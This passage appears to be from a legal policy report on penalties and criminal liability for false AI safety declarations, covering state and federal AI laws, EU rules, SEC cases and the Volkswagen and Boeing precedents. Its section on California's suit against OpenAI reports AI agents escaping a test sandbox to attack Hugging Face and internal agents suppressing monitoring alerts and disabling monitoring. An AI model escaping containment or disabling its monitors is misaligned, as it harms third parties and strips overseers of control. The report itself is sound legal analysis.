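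Under the FRONTIER bill, each day counts as a separate violation only while the violation "continues". If a developer is required to publish a framework and has not done so, the violation plainly continues each day. The bill is less clear about false statements than its sponsors' summary, "up to $1M per violation per day", suggests. A developer could argue that it finished making an inaccurate statement on the day it published the report. The government could answer that the bill also forbids a developer to "convey a false impression" in the report, and that a misleading report conveys that impression for as long as it stays online. In the example of the eight tests, the two readings differ by $199 million.

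The bill's registration clause has a similar ambiguity. It is in the same section as the general penalty, which applies to any developer that "violates this section". A prosecutor could therefore seek $1 million a day for a false address, even though the registration clause sets the figure at $10,000. Courts normally apply a specific rule over a general one, which would also be sensible here.

Most of these questions don't arise under European law, because the 3 percent ceiling applies to the fine as a whole. The ceiling is the same however long the infringement lasts, but the Commission considers duration when it chooses an amount below it. A provider that leaves a false answer uncorrected for a year may therefore pay more than one that corrects it in a week.

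### The penalties for the under-reported training run

In the invented case, the developer reported 0.9 × 10^26 operations instead of 1.3 × 10^26. Suppose that its annual revenue is €2 billion, it releases one model, nobody discovers the truth for 365 days, and every law in the table is fully in force, which for Illinois means 2028 or later. The company has tested its model for catastrophic risk every quarter, but because it claims to be below the threshold, it has not published a framework or transparency report, or sent any summaries of risk from internal use.

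The penalties in the three states are for the six documents the developer did not produce: the framework, the transparency report and four quarterly summaries. The false number carries no penalty because it is not a statement about catastrophic risk.

| Law or bill | Violations | Ceiling after one year |
|---|---|---|
| California | Six missing documents | $6 million |
| New York | Six missing documents and no registration | $16.4 million |
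| Illinois | Six missing documents, no audit and no registration | $19.4 million |
| FRONTIER bill | Missing framework and transparency report, each counted daily, and no registration | $734 million |
| EU AI Act | False answer to the Commission | €60 million |

The New York and Illinois figures assume that the higher ceiling applies from the second violation in the same lawsuit. New York's total is then $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each of the next five, and $365,000 for a year of the daily registration penalty. If the higher ceiling applied only after an earlier judgment, New York's total would fall to $6.4 million and Illinois's to $7.4 million. Together, the three states could therefore seek about $20 million to $42 million. The actual amount could be far lower, because each court would judge severity for itself.

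The federal figure is so much larger almost entirely because the fines accrue daily. Two missing documents at $1 million each per day come to $730 million over the year, and the missing registration adds $3.65 million. Late quarterly summaries and the missing audit would raise the total further. Time matters much less under state law. If the company confessed after ten days, its maximum fine would fall from $6 million to $2 million in California, and from $734 million to about $20 million under the federal bill.

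In Europe, the Commission could fine the company for the false figure itself, but only if the Commission had formally requested it. In China, the false figure would matter only if it was part of the filing. In South Korea, the ministry could fine the company only if it discovered the problem and ordered a correction, and the company then refused.

The result changes if the developer had already registered in New York because of another model and the Financial Services office had added a question about training compute to the form. An answer of 0.9 would then be false information, and the penalty would reach $365,000 after a year. That is a small sum, but the office could impose it based on the training records alone.

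### The missing penalty for smaller developers

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only a "large frontier developer". A company that has trained a model above the compute threshold but earned $500 million or less in the previous calendar year can therefore break the rule without owing the penalty. It also owes no penalty for failing to publish a transparency report or hiding a safety incident, although the act requires smaller developers to publish these reports and disclose such incidents. New York's amended act has the same gap in almost the same words, and Illinois also limits its main penalty to large developers.

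The gap could matter because a company can train a frontier model with investors' money long before it has customers. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a start-up that earned $400 million last year and is on course for $3 billion this year does not become a large developer until January, regardless of what it says about its models before then. A subsidiary of a large technology company cannot avoid large-developer status in this way, because the test includes affiliates' revenue.

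The gap seems to have arisen from the September 2025 amendments to SB 53. The bill had previously been aimed only at large developers. The amendments added lighter duties for smaller frontier developers, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as keeping all frontier developers under "baseline transparency and reporting requirements". The committee did not explain why the baseline had no penalty. Legislators may have wanted to spare young companies, or simply left the old penalty clause unchanged. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, had instead argued that the bill put too much weight on a developer's size, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small firm with a powerful model.

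California's Unfair Competition Law might fill part of the gap. It lets public prosecutors treat a breach of almost any other statute as an unlawful business practice and seek a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. A smaller developer would reply that the Legislature chose to penalise only large companies and that a prosecutor should not use another law to override that choice. SB 53's protections for employees do cover smaller developers, so an engineer at one could safely report a false statement to the Attorney General, but the Attorney General could not seek a penalty under the act. The FRONTIER bill avoids the problem by making any "frontier developer" liable. California could do the same by deleting the word "large" from the parts of the clause that concern false statements, transparency reports and incidents. The severity test would let a court keep the penalty small for a small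 company.

### How the ceilings fell

California's first attempt, SB 1047 in 2024, tied its penalties to the cost of training. A developer whose model killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety would have owed up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. Because the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalties would have been at least about $10 million and $30 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by size and expense instead of by how people used them. He did not object that the penalties were too harsh, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

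SB 53 replaced those penalties for harm with penalties for transparency failures. An earlier version of the bill had tiered fines that rose with the seriousness of the violation, up to $10 million. In September 2025, amendments replaced the tiers with the single $1 million ceiling, as one of the concessions to the bill's opponents. The Assembly committee called the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047.

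The cut did not satisfy the three business groups. In a joint letter, they called $1 million "excessive" for what might be a paperwork error and said the bill risked "punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes". They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and for enforcement only against material failures, but the penalty clause as passed includes neither.

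Their argument is weak for false statements because of the materiality test and the good-faith exception. It is stronger for late or incomplete documents, where a developer must rely on the Attorney General's judgement and the court's view of severity. A correction period would help a company that had overlooked a form. But it would also let a company that had lied wait until it was caught, then correct the document and pay no fine, so any such period should exclude deliberate falsehoods.

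In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It said SB 53 would create "a level playing field" by making companies answer for their published commitments or face monetary penalties. On Anthropic's reasoning, the important step was to make disclosure compulsory for every large competitor, and it did not ask for a maximum penalty above $1 million. But a duty levels the field only if the penalty is large enough to make the least scrupulous competitor comply, and Anthropic did not discuss in the letter whether $1 million is enough.

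New York's reduction was larger in dollars. The RAISE Act as first passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2025) note that the Attorney General could also have sought an injunction or a declaration that the developer had broken the law. Governor Hochul signed the act on condition that legislators would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments cut both maximum fines by 90 percent. They also removed the yearly audit, the protections for employees who report dangers, and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, so the Attorney General no longer has express power to seek an injunction.

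In the part of her memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul complains of vague duties but does not mention the size of the fines. The clearest reason for cutting the fines is that she and the legislature wanted to match California. Morrison Foerster sees a benefit for developers, since companies that must comply in several states can use much the same documents for each. But New York kept a $3 million ceiling for later violations, which matching California did not require because California has never adopted it.

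The amended clause cut the penalty to one tenth of its former size, but New York's Attorney General no longer has to prove that a developer knew its declaration was false. This makes cases easier to win, and more cases will qualify. To make up for the smaller penalty, though, the Attorney General would have to win about ten times as often. The old law was harsher on deliberate lies when there was good evidence that they were deliberate.

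## The first enforcement actions against AI developers

State authorities that have gone to court over AI developers' safety claims have so far used laws much older than the AI statutes. In the main case, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

### California's suit against OpenAI

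In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

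Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how it tests its models. According to the complaint, the company said it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also described robust monitoring and "sandboxes", sealed test environments that could stop a model from breaking out. Bonta claims that OpenAI removed protections from the models it was testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and broke its own internal policies. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

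The assurance of "constant oversight" would be easier to disprove than that of "appropriate safeguards", because it is a factual claim and OpenAI's records should show whether anyone was watching. "Appropriate safeguards" is closer to an opinion, and OpenAI could argue that no reasonable reader would take it as a guarantee. OpenAI might also argue that its engineers honestly believed the sandbox was secure. That defence would be stronger under SB 53, which has a good-faith exception. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a public prosecutor need only show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, whatever the speaker believed.

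The nuisance claim does not require a false statement. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that a public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability against former lead-paint manufacturers for advertising paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers, and they later settled for $305 million. But lead paint was already in people's houses, whereas much of the harm Bonta describes is the risk of future attacks, so a judge may hesitate to extend the doctrine that far.

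Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, including monitoring systems and secure test environments. He also seeks the return of money obtained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The profits could be hard to identify because OpenAI was testing unreleased models, which earned nothing directly. The state would have to link the company's revenue to its statements or to the savings from weaker safeguards.

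The penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half the ceiling for a single violation of SB 53. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted misleading communications instead. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. To count violations this way, the state would need similar evidence of how many people received OpenAI's assurances.

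In a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure comes from OpenAI's own count of loss-of-control incidents, and International Business Times UK points out that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that he said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. His point about other laboratories may help persuade a judge that the problem is technically difficult,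 but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI told the public its tests were under control when they were not. No ruling had been reported by late November.

### Why SB 53 is missing from the suit

The caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the section of the Civil Code that lets public bodies act against a nuisance. The complaint makes no separate claim under SB 53, although OpenAI is the kind of company that law was written to regulate. The state could still argue, as part of its unfair-competition claim, that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice.

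The most likely explanation is that the hack fell outside SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. The state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody reported either. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, says Governor Newsom was wrong to veto the earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ziosi and co-authors, in a report published six days before the suit, also concluded that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

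SB 53 also penalises false statements about catastrophic risk and failures to follow a published safety framework, even without a reportable incident. Bonta's allegations about sandboxes and internal policies come close to describing both violations. But he would have to show either that the statements concerned incidents on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, or that the internal policies were part of the published framework, and OpenAI could contest each point at length.

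The older laws also let Bonta seek other remedies and challenge earlier conduct. Under SB 53 he could seek only a monetary penalty, and only for conduct since 1 January 2026. The Unfair Competition Law has a four-year limitation period, so the state can include assurances that OpenAI gave long before SB 53 existed. If Bonta later finds a clear breach of SB 53, he can ask the court for permission to add that claim.

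These advantages depend on the statements being public. If OpenAI had instead given a regulator a false compute figure in confidence, no consumer would have read it, and a prosecutor would have needed a law against false statements to government.

### Other states and the chief executive

Florida sued OpenAI over its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company falsely assured users that the product was safe while it encouraged self-harm and violence. The suit makes ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits. By November, at least eight states were suing over harm from ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press.

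Florida also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* explains that Florida's deceptive-practices law allows personal liability for officers who directed a deceptive practice or knowingly permitted it. To hold Altman liable on that basis, the state will have to connect him to particular claims about ChatGPT. Bonta's complaint names no individual, but its defendants include 100 unnamed "Does", a standard way for California to add people or companies later.

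These suits concern a product people use at home, so the states can point to identifiable consumers and injuries. California's suit is unusual because it concerns how a company tests models that the public has never used. It is therefore a better guide to how courts might treat the matters that development declarations cover, although OpenAI made the disputed statements to the general public.

A state also takes an economic risk when it sues a leading developer. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of venture capital linked to the industry in 2026, about half of it connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that, according to budget projections, this money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued despite this risk, but a smaller state trying to attract a data centre might not.

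### Compelling developers to answer

Before suing, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. His office announced it at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law.

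In the complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He does not call these answers false. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Both may be sincere if they disagree about how much detail the subpoenas required, but outsiders cannot judge without seeing the subpoenas and the full response.

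California can ask a judge to enforce an investigative subpoena, but an incomplete first answer does not automatically lead to a fine. Suing gives Bonta another way to get the evidence, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. His office has also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, and current or former employees may respond.

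Other states have made their own demands. New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in June on behalf of a coalition, according to the Miami Herald, whose unnamed source said the subpoena covered advertising, health data, minors and internal company policies. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued its own subpoena in August. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight". But the legal basis, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), is the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, so Alabama would need to find a deceptive practice, not just a poorly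 supervised test, to win a case.

An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in September 2026 that the agency was investigating several AI laboratories. The FTC can compel a company to answer written questions under oath, but its power to punish a first deception is limited. It usually has to obtain an order against the company before it can seek penalties, which can exceed $50,000 for each violation of that order. In 2021, the Supreme Court also ended the FTC's main method of recovering consumers' money directly through the federal courts. The investigation may therefore be more likely to uncover facts than to result in a large fine.

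The European Commission has a stronger tool, the binding information request. It issued such requests in August 2026, the month its power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false answer. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write.

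The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of turnover for an incomplete answer. If OpenAI had answered a precise European request as Bonta describes, the Commission could have fined it for the answer alone. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million under its merger rules for giving misleading information when it bought WhatsApp. Facebook had told officials that it could not reliably match user accounts between the two services automatically.

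The European method also avoids much of the argument about which statements the law covers, because the regulator chooses the question. But it depends on officials knowing what to ask. They could not have asked about escaped agents in July if neither they nor the developer knew of the escape.

### Complaints from outside government

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53 about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's safety framework, which requires special safeguards for such models. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not kept its commitments, which Fortune notes are legally binding under SB 53.

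If the accusation were correct, it would make a simpler SB 53 case than the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General would compare the framework's text with what OpenAI did at launch, and would not need to prove an injury, a false statement or anyone's state of mind. The good-faith exception would not apply. The main dispute would probably be about what the framework required. No known penalty has followed. The Midas Project could not seek one itself, and when the Attorney General sued OpenAI nine months later, he based the case on a different event and other laws.

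Private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The plaintiffs want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs under this law must show they have lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose main concern is a future catastrophe.

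The groups mostly accept what the developers have said about danger and use it against them. Their complaint quotes Altman on the end of the world and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Bonta also relies on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Because both cases rest partly on honest statements, lawyers at other developers may advise their clients to disclose less, unless concealment is clearly riskier.

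### False claims about AI to investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has more experience with false statements about AI than any of these authorities. Its cases concern "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI to attract investors or clients. The companies and individuals in the four cases below all settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

| Case | What the SEC found to be false | Who paid |
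|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | That its investment software used AI to learn from clients' data | The company, $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | That it was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The company, $175,000 |
| Rimar Capital, 2024 | That it used AI to trade automatically for clients | The chief executive, a $250,000 penalty and about $214,000 in surrendered gains and interest; a board member, $60,000 |
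| Presto Automation, 2025 | That its drive-through system removed the need for human order-takers | Nobody; the SEC cited the company's cooperation and finances |

These penalties are smaller than the SB 53 ceiling, but the companies were smaller too. The SEC won because it could check the claims against simple facts, such as whether the software existed or whether people were taking the orders. A claim that a model is safe enough to test would be much harder to disprove. The Rimar case is the closest to how a personal-liability rule for AI developers might work, since the two individuals paid the penalties themselves.

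The SEC could soon have a larger role. Anthropic has filed a registration statement to sell shares to the public, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes its warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The Miami Herald says OpenAI is also heading for a stock-market listing. Once a developer has public shareholders, hiding a serious loss of control could mislead them about what their shares are worth, and the SEC could pursue the responsible executives as well as the company.

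## Criminal offences and the people who can be prosecuted

The states' lawsuits over AI developers' safety claims are civil, and a developer that loses one can pay from company funds. In a criminal case, a prosecutor can also charge the people who made a false declaration and ask a court to imprison them. The three state AI laws don't make false declarations a crime, so a prosecutor would need a general offence. The most likely one is section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which makes it a crime to lie to the federal government. Federal prosecutors use it routinely. TRAC, which compiles federal court records, counted 218 prosecutions and 190 convictions under it in about the first six months of the 2026 fiscal year, up to March.

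### What a prosecutor must prove

Under *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, a person can commit the offence by hiding a material fact through a "trick, scheme, or device", by making a materially false statement, or by using a document that they know contains one. The person need not be under oath. Suppose the developer in the invented case tells a federal agency that it used 0.9 × 10^26 operations when the true total is 1.3 × 10^26. To convict anyone of making a false statement, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the statement was false and material, that the person had a guilty state of mind, and that the matter fell within federal jurisdiction.

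Prosecutors can easily show that a compute total is false by comparing it with the training logs. Proving that a selective report is false is harder, because many courts refuse to treat a literally true statement as false even if it misleads. A developer that described eight reassuring tests and left out two alarming ones might therefore escape a false-statement charge. The prosecutor could charge concealment instead, but only if the developer had a legal duty to disclose the other two results. In 2008 a federal appeal court overturned the concealment convictions of David Safavian, a government official, because he had no legal duty to disclose the facts he left out. A statute that required developers to disclose every test result would create that duty.

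A false statement can be material even if the agency neither believed it nor acted on it. The figure of 0.9 is plainly material if it determines whether the developer has any reporting duties.

The speaker must also have acted "knowingly and willfully". An engineer who makes an arithmetic mistake commits no crime, however careless she was. Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that proving wilfulness means proving the speaker knew it was unlawful to lie, but not that she knew which statute applied. Many federal forms carry a warning about section 1001 above the signature, which makes that knowledge easier to prove.

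Finally, the matter must fall within the jurisdiction of the executive, legislative or judicial branch of the federal government. The Department of Justice's *Department or Agency* explains that Congress added this wording in 1996, after the Supreme Court decided that a court was neither a "department" nor an "agency", the terms in the older text. The section covers only some statements to Congress. A lie to a committee conducting an authorised investigation is covered, but a false claim in an ordinary lobbying letter probably is not.

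The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight if the offence involves terrorism. A court can fine a person up to $250,000 and a company up to $500,000, or in either case up to twice the gain or loss from the crime.

### Reports to states, federal agencies and international bodies

A false incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services would almost certainly fall outside section 1001, because no federal agency funds or supervises the reporting system under SB 53. Courts have applied the section to lies told to state agencies, but only where a federal agency had a direct interest in the matter. In 1993 one appeal court upheld the conviction of a water-plant operator who had sent false test data to Oklahoma officials, because the Environmental Protection Agency kept authority over the state's programme. In 1989 the appeal court that covers California overturned convictions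 for lying to Oregon's unemployment office, which paid the benefits from state money.

There is one possible exception. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's own. A developer that chose this option would report to a federal agency, so section 1001 would apply.

Lying to a state can still be a state crime. In California, a person who knowingly files a false "instrument" with a public office faces up to three years in prison. Lawyers dispute which documents count as instruments, and a quarterly risk summary might not qualify. New York's equivalent fits better because it covers almost any written document that a person files with intent to defraud the state. The maximum sentence is four years. A developer that falsified its registration to avoid New York's fees or duties might well have that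 intent.

Under the FRONTIER bill, developers would send incident reports, summaries of internal risk and registrations to an Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, so section 1001 would plainly cover these documents. This would partly fill the gap left by the bill's own false-statement clause. Section 1001 covers transparency reports less clearly, because a developer only has to publish them on a website. However, the bill requires a developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy if it redacts a publication, and to send the report itself if it defers publication because of a confidential deployment. A prosecutor could base a charge on either document.

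Section 1001 already covers some statements that developers make, such as answers to Federal Trade Commission investigators. It probably also covers information that a company volunteers to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, because the offence is not limited to statements required by law.

No international body yet collects declarations about AI training. If one did, the reporting route would determine whether section 1001 applied. American chemical companies declare certain activities to the Commerce Department, and the government uses the information in its own declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. A company's lie can fall under section 1001 because the company first reports to a federal agency. If an AI developer reported directly to a foreign inspectorate, a prosecutor would struggle to show that the matter was within federal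 jurisdiction. Congress could solve this by requiring developers to report through a federal agency or by creating a separate offence.

### Perjury, obstruction and fraud

The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2018) gives the same five-year maximum sentence for three other federal crimes: perjury, persuading someone else to commit it, and conspiring to do either. Some federal obstruction and fraud charges carry much longer sentences.

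| Offence | What distinguishes it | Maximum prison term | Would it cover the false compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | No oath, but a federal matter | 5 years | Yes, if the developer gave it to a federal agency |
| Perjury | An oath, or a written declaration under penalty of perjury | 5 years | Only if someone swore to it |
| Obstruction of an agency proceeding | Corrupt interference with a pending proceeding | 5 years | Only if the agency had already opened a proceeding |
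| Falsifying or destroying records | Intent to impede a federal investigation or the administration of a federal matter | 20 years | Yes, if someone created a false record or altered the logs for that purpose |
| Wire fraud | A scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using electronic communications | 20 years | Only if the target was someone's money or property |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | An agreement to obstruct a government function by deceit | 5 years | Yes, if two people agreed to mislead the agency |

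Perjury has little relevance to the current AI laws because they do not require sworn declarations. Early versions of California's SB 1047 would have required certification under penalty of perjury, but legislators dropped that requirement in August 2024, before they passed the bill. Wire fraud carries a long sentence but is of limited use against someone who deceives a regulator. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court overturned mail-fraud convictions over false statements in applications for Louisiana video-poker licences, because a licence the state has not yet issued is not its property. A regulator that receives a false compute figure also loses information and control, but no property. Wire fraud would fit better if the same figure appeared in a pitch to investors, because their money would be at stake.

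### How a company becomes guilty

A company can commit these crimes only through people. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railway that paid illegal rebates, American federal courts have held a company guilty if an employee committed the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be junior, and the company can be guilty even if its written policy prohibited the conduct. In the invented case, one manager who deliberately filed the figure of 0.9 would be enough to make the company guilty.

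The manager can be guilty without having signed the form, because federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves. Suppose the manager told the engineer to leave out the second training stage and then passed the total to an executive, who signed believing it was complete. The manager is guilty even though the executive is not. The engineer's position depends on what she knew about the form. According to a Mondaq overview of criminal liability for generative AI, a person who helps with a crime must intend it to succeed, and mere knowledge or passive involvement is not enough.

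If nobody gave such an instruction, and the reinforcement learning team and the staff who completed the form each knew only part of the truth, no individual is guilty of making a false statement, but the company might be. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by cashing several cheques at once, and the bank had failed to report the withdrawals. An appeal court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. Later courts have been reluctant to use this method to prove intent, since a failure of two departments to talk to each other does not mean that the company intended to deceive anyone. Section 1001 requires wilfulness, so a prosecutor would probably still need to prove that at least one person was dishonest.

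A prosecutor can use the rule against deliberately avoiding the truth when an executive did not know a fact, but only if the executive believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The rule might cover an executive who told staff never to send her compute totals in writing, but it would not cover one who was too busy to ask.

### Volkswagen's emissions deception

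Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. In 2014, researchers who had tested the cars on the road with portable equipment published results that did not match the official ones. For more than a year, Volkswagen staff gave regulators false technical explanations. In August 2015, an employee told California's regulator about the software, against his managers' instructions. Other employees deleted thousands of documents as the investigation approached.

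In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and accepted three years of probation under an independent monitor. The evidence was unusually strong because engineers had written the deception into software that anyone with one of the cars could test. A false summary of an AI company's internal risk tests would leave no such evidence outside the company.

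An American court sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software and later cooperated with prosecutors, to 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan and misled regulators in meetings, received seven years. In a letter to the judge, Schmidt wrote that he had followed a script agreed with management and felt misused by his own company.

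American prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial opened in 2024 and soon stopped because of his health. He denies wrongdoing. In 2025, almost ten years after the discovery of the software, a German court convicted four other former managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to prison.

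### Boeing and the acquitted pilot

Boeing's case is closer to what a prosecutor might face with an AI developer, because different people at the company knew different things. The 737 MAX had a flight-control system, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and then extended it to low speeds. The group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training pilots needed did not learn of the change and removed MCAS from its training report. MCAS later contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

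Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, dealt with that group. After noticing the system's low-speed behaviour in a simulator in November 2016, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The word "unknowingly" helped his defence for his earlier statements. For the period after that, prosecutors had to show that he understood the change and deliberately kept it from the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never properly told him about it. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

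Charging Forkner with wire fraud may have made the case harder to prove, because prosecutors had to connect what he told the FAA with a scheme to obtain money from airlines. Under section 1001, they would not have had to prove any link to money, though they would still have had to prove what he knew.

Boeing itself was never convicted. In 2021 it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal penalty and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. In return, the Justice Department deferred a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The department noted that other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the wider use of MCAS. In 2024 it found that Boeing had broken the agreement, and a judge then rejected a proposed guilty plea. The two sides made a new agreement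 in 2025, worth about $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the charge that November.

Nobody at Boeing went to prison. The former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle a civil claim that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety, without admitting or denying it. He had left the company with about $62 million in pay and benefits.

### Managers who made no statement

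Legislators can make it an offence for a senior manager to fail to prevent a falsehood, so that prosecutors do not have to prove the manager knew of it. American food and drug law already holds managers liable for violations they fail to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The company's president, John Park, had delegated the problem to others. He was convicted and fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had not done so. The prosecution did not have to prove dishonest intent, but Park could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

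Later penalties under this responsible-corporate-officer doctrine were heavier. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours over marketing that understated the risk of addiction. They received probation and agreed to pay $34.5 million between them, without admitting that they knew of the false claims. Two owners of an Iowa egg company were each jailed for three months over a 2010 salmonella outbreak, and an appeal court upheld the sentences. The Purdue case is more relevant here because the underlying offence was false information about a product's danger.

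Section 1001 requires knowledge, so prosecutors could not apply *Park* to a false AI declaration under it, and Congress would have to write a new offence. The FRONTIER bill would make it easier to identify whom to charge, since a developer's annual auditor would have to assess how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for its safety framework. But the bill creates no offence for those people. A short maximum sentence for failing to prevent a false compute total would be defensible, because a responsible officer can have someone check the logs. The same rule would be much harsher if applied to a mistaken judgement about whether a model could help build a weapon.

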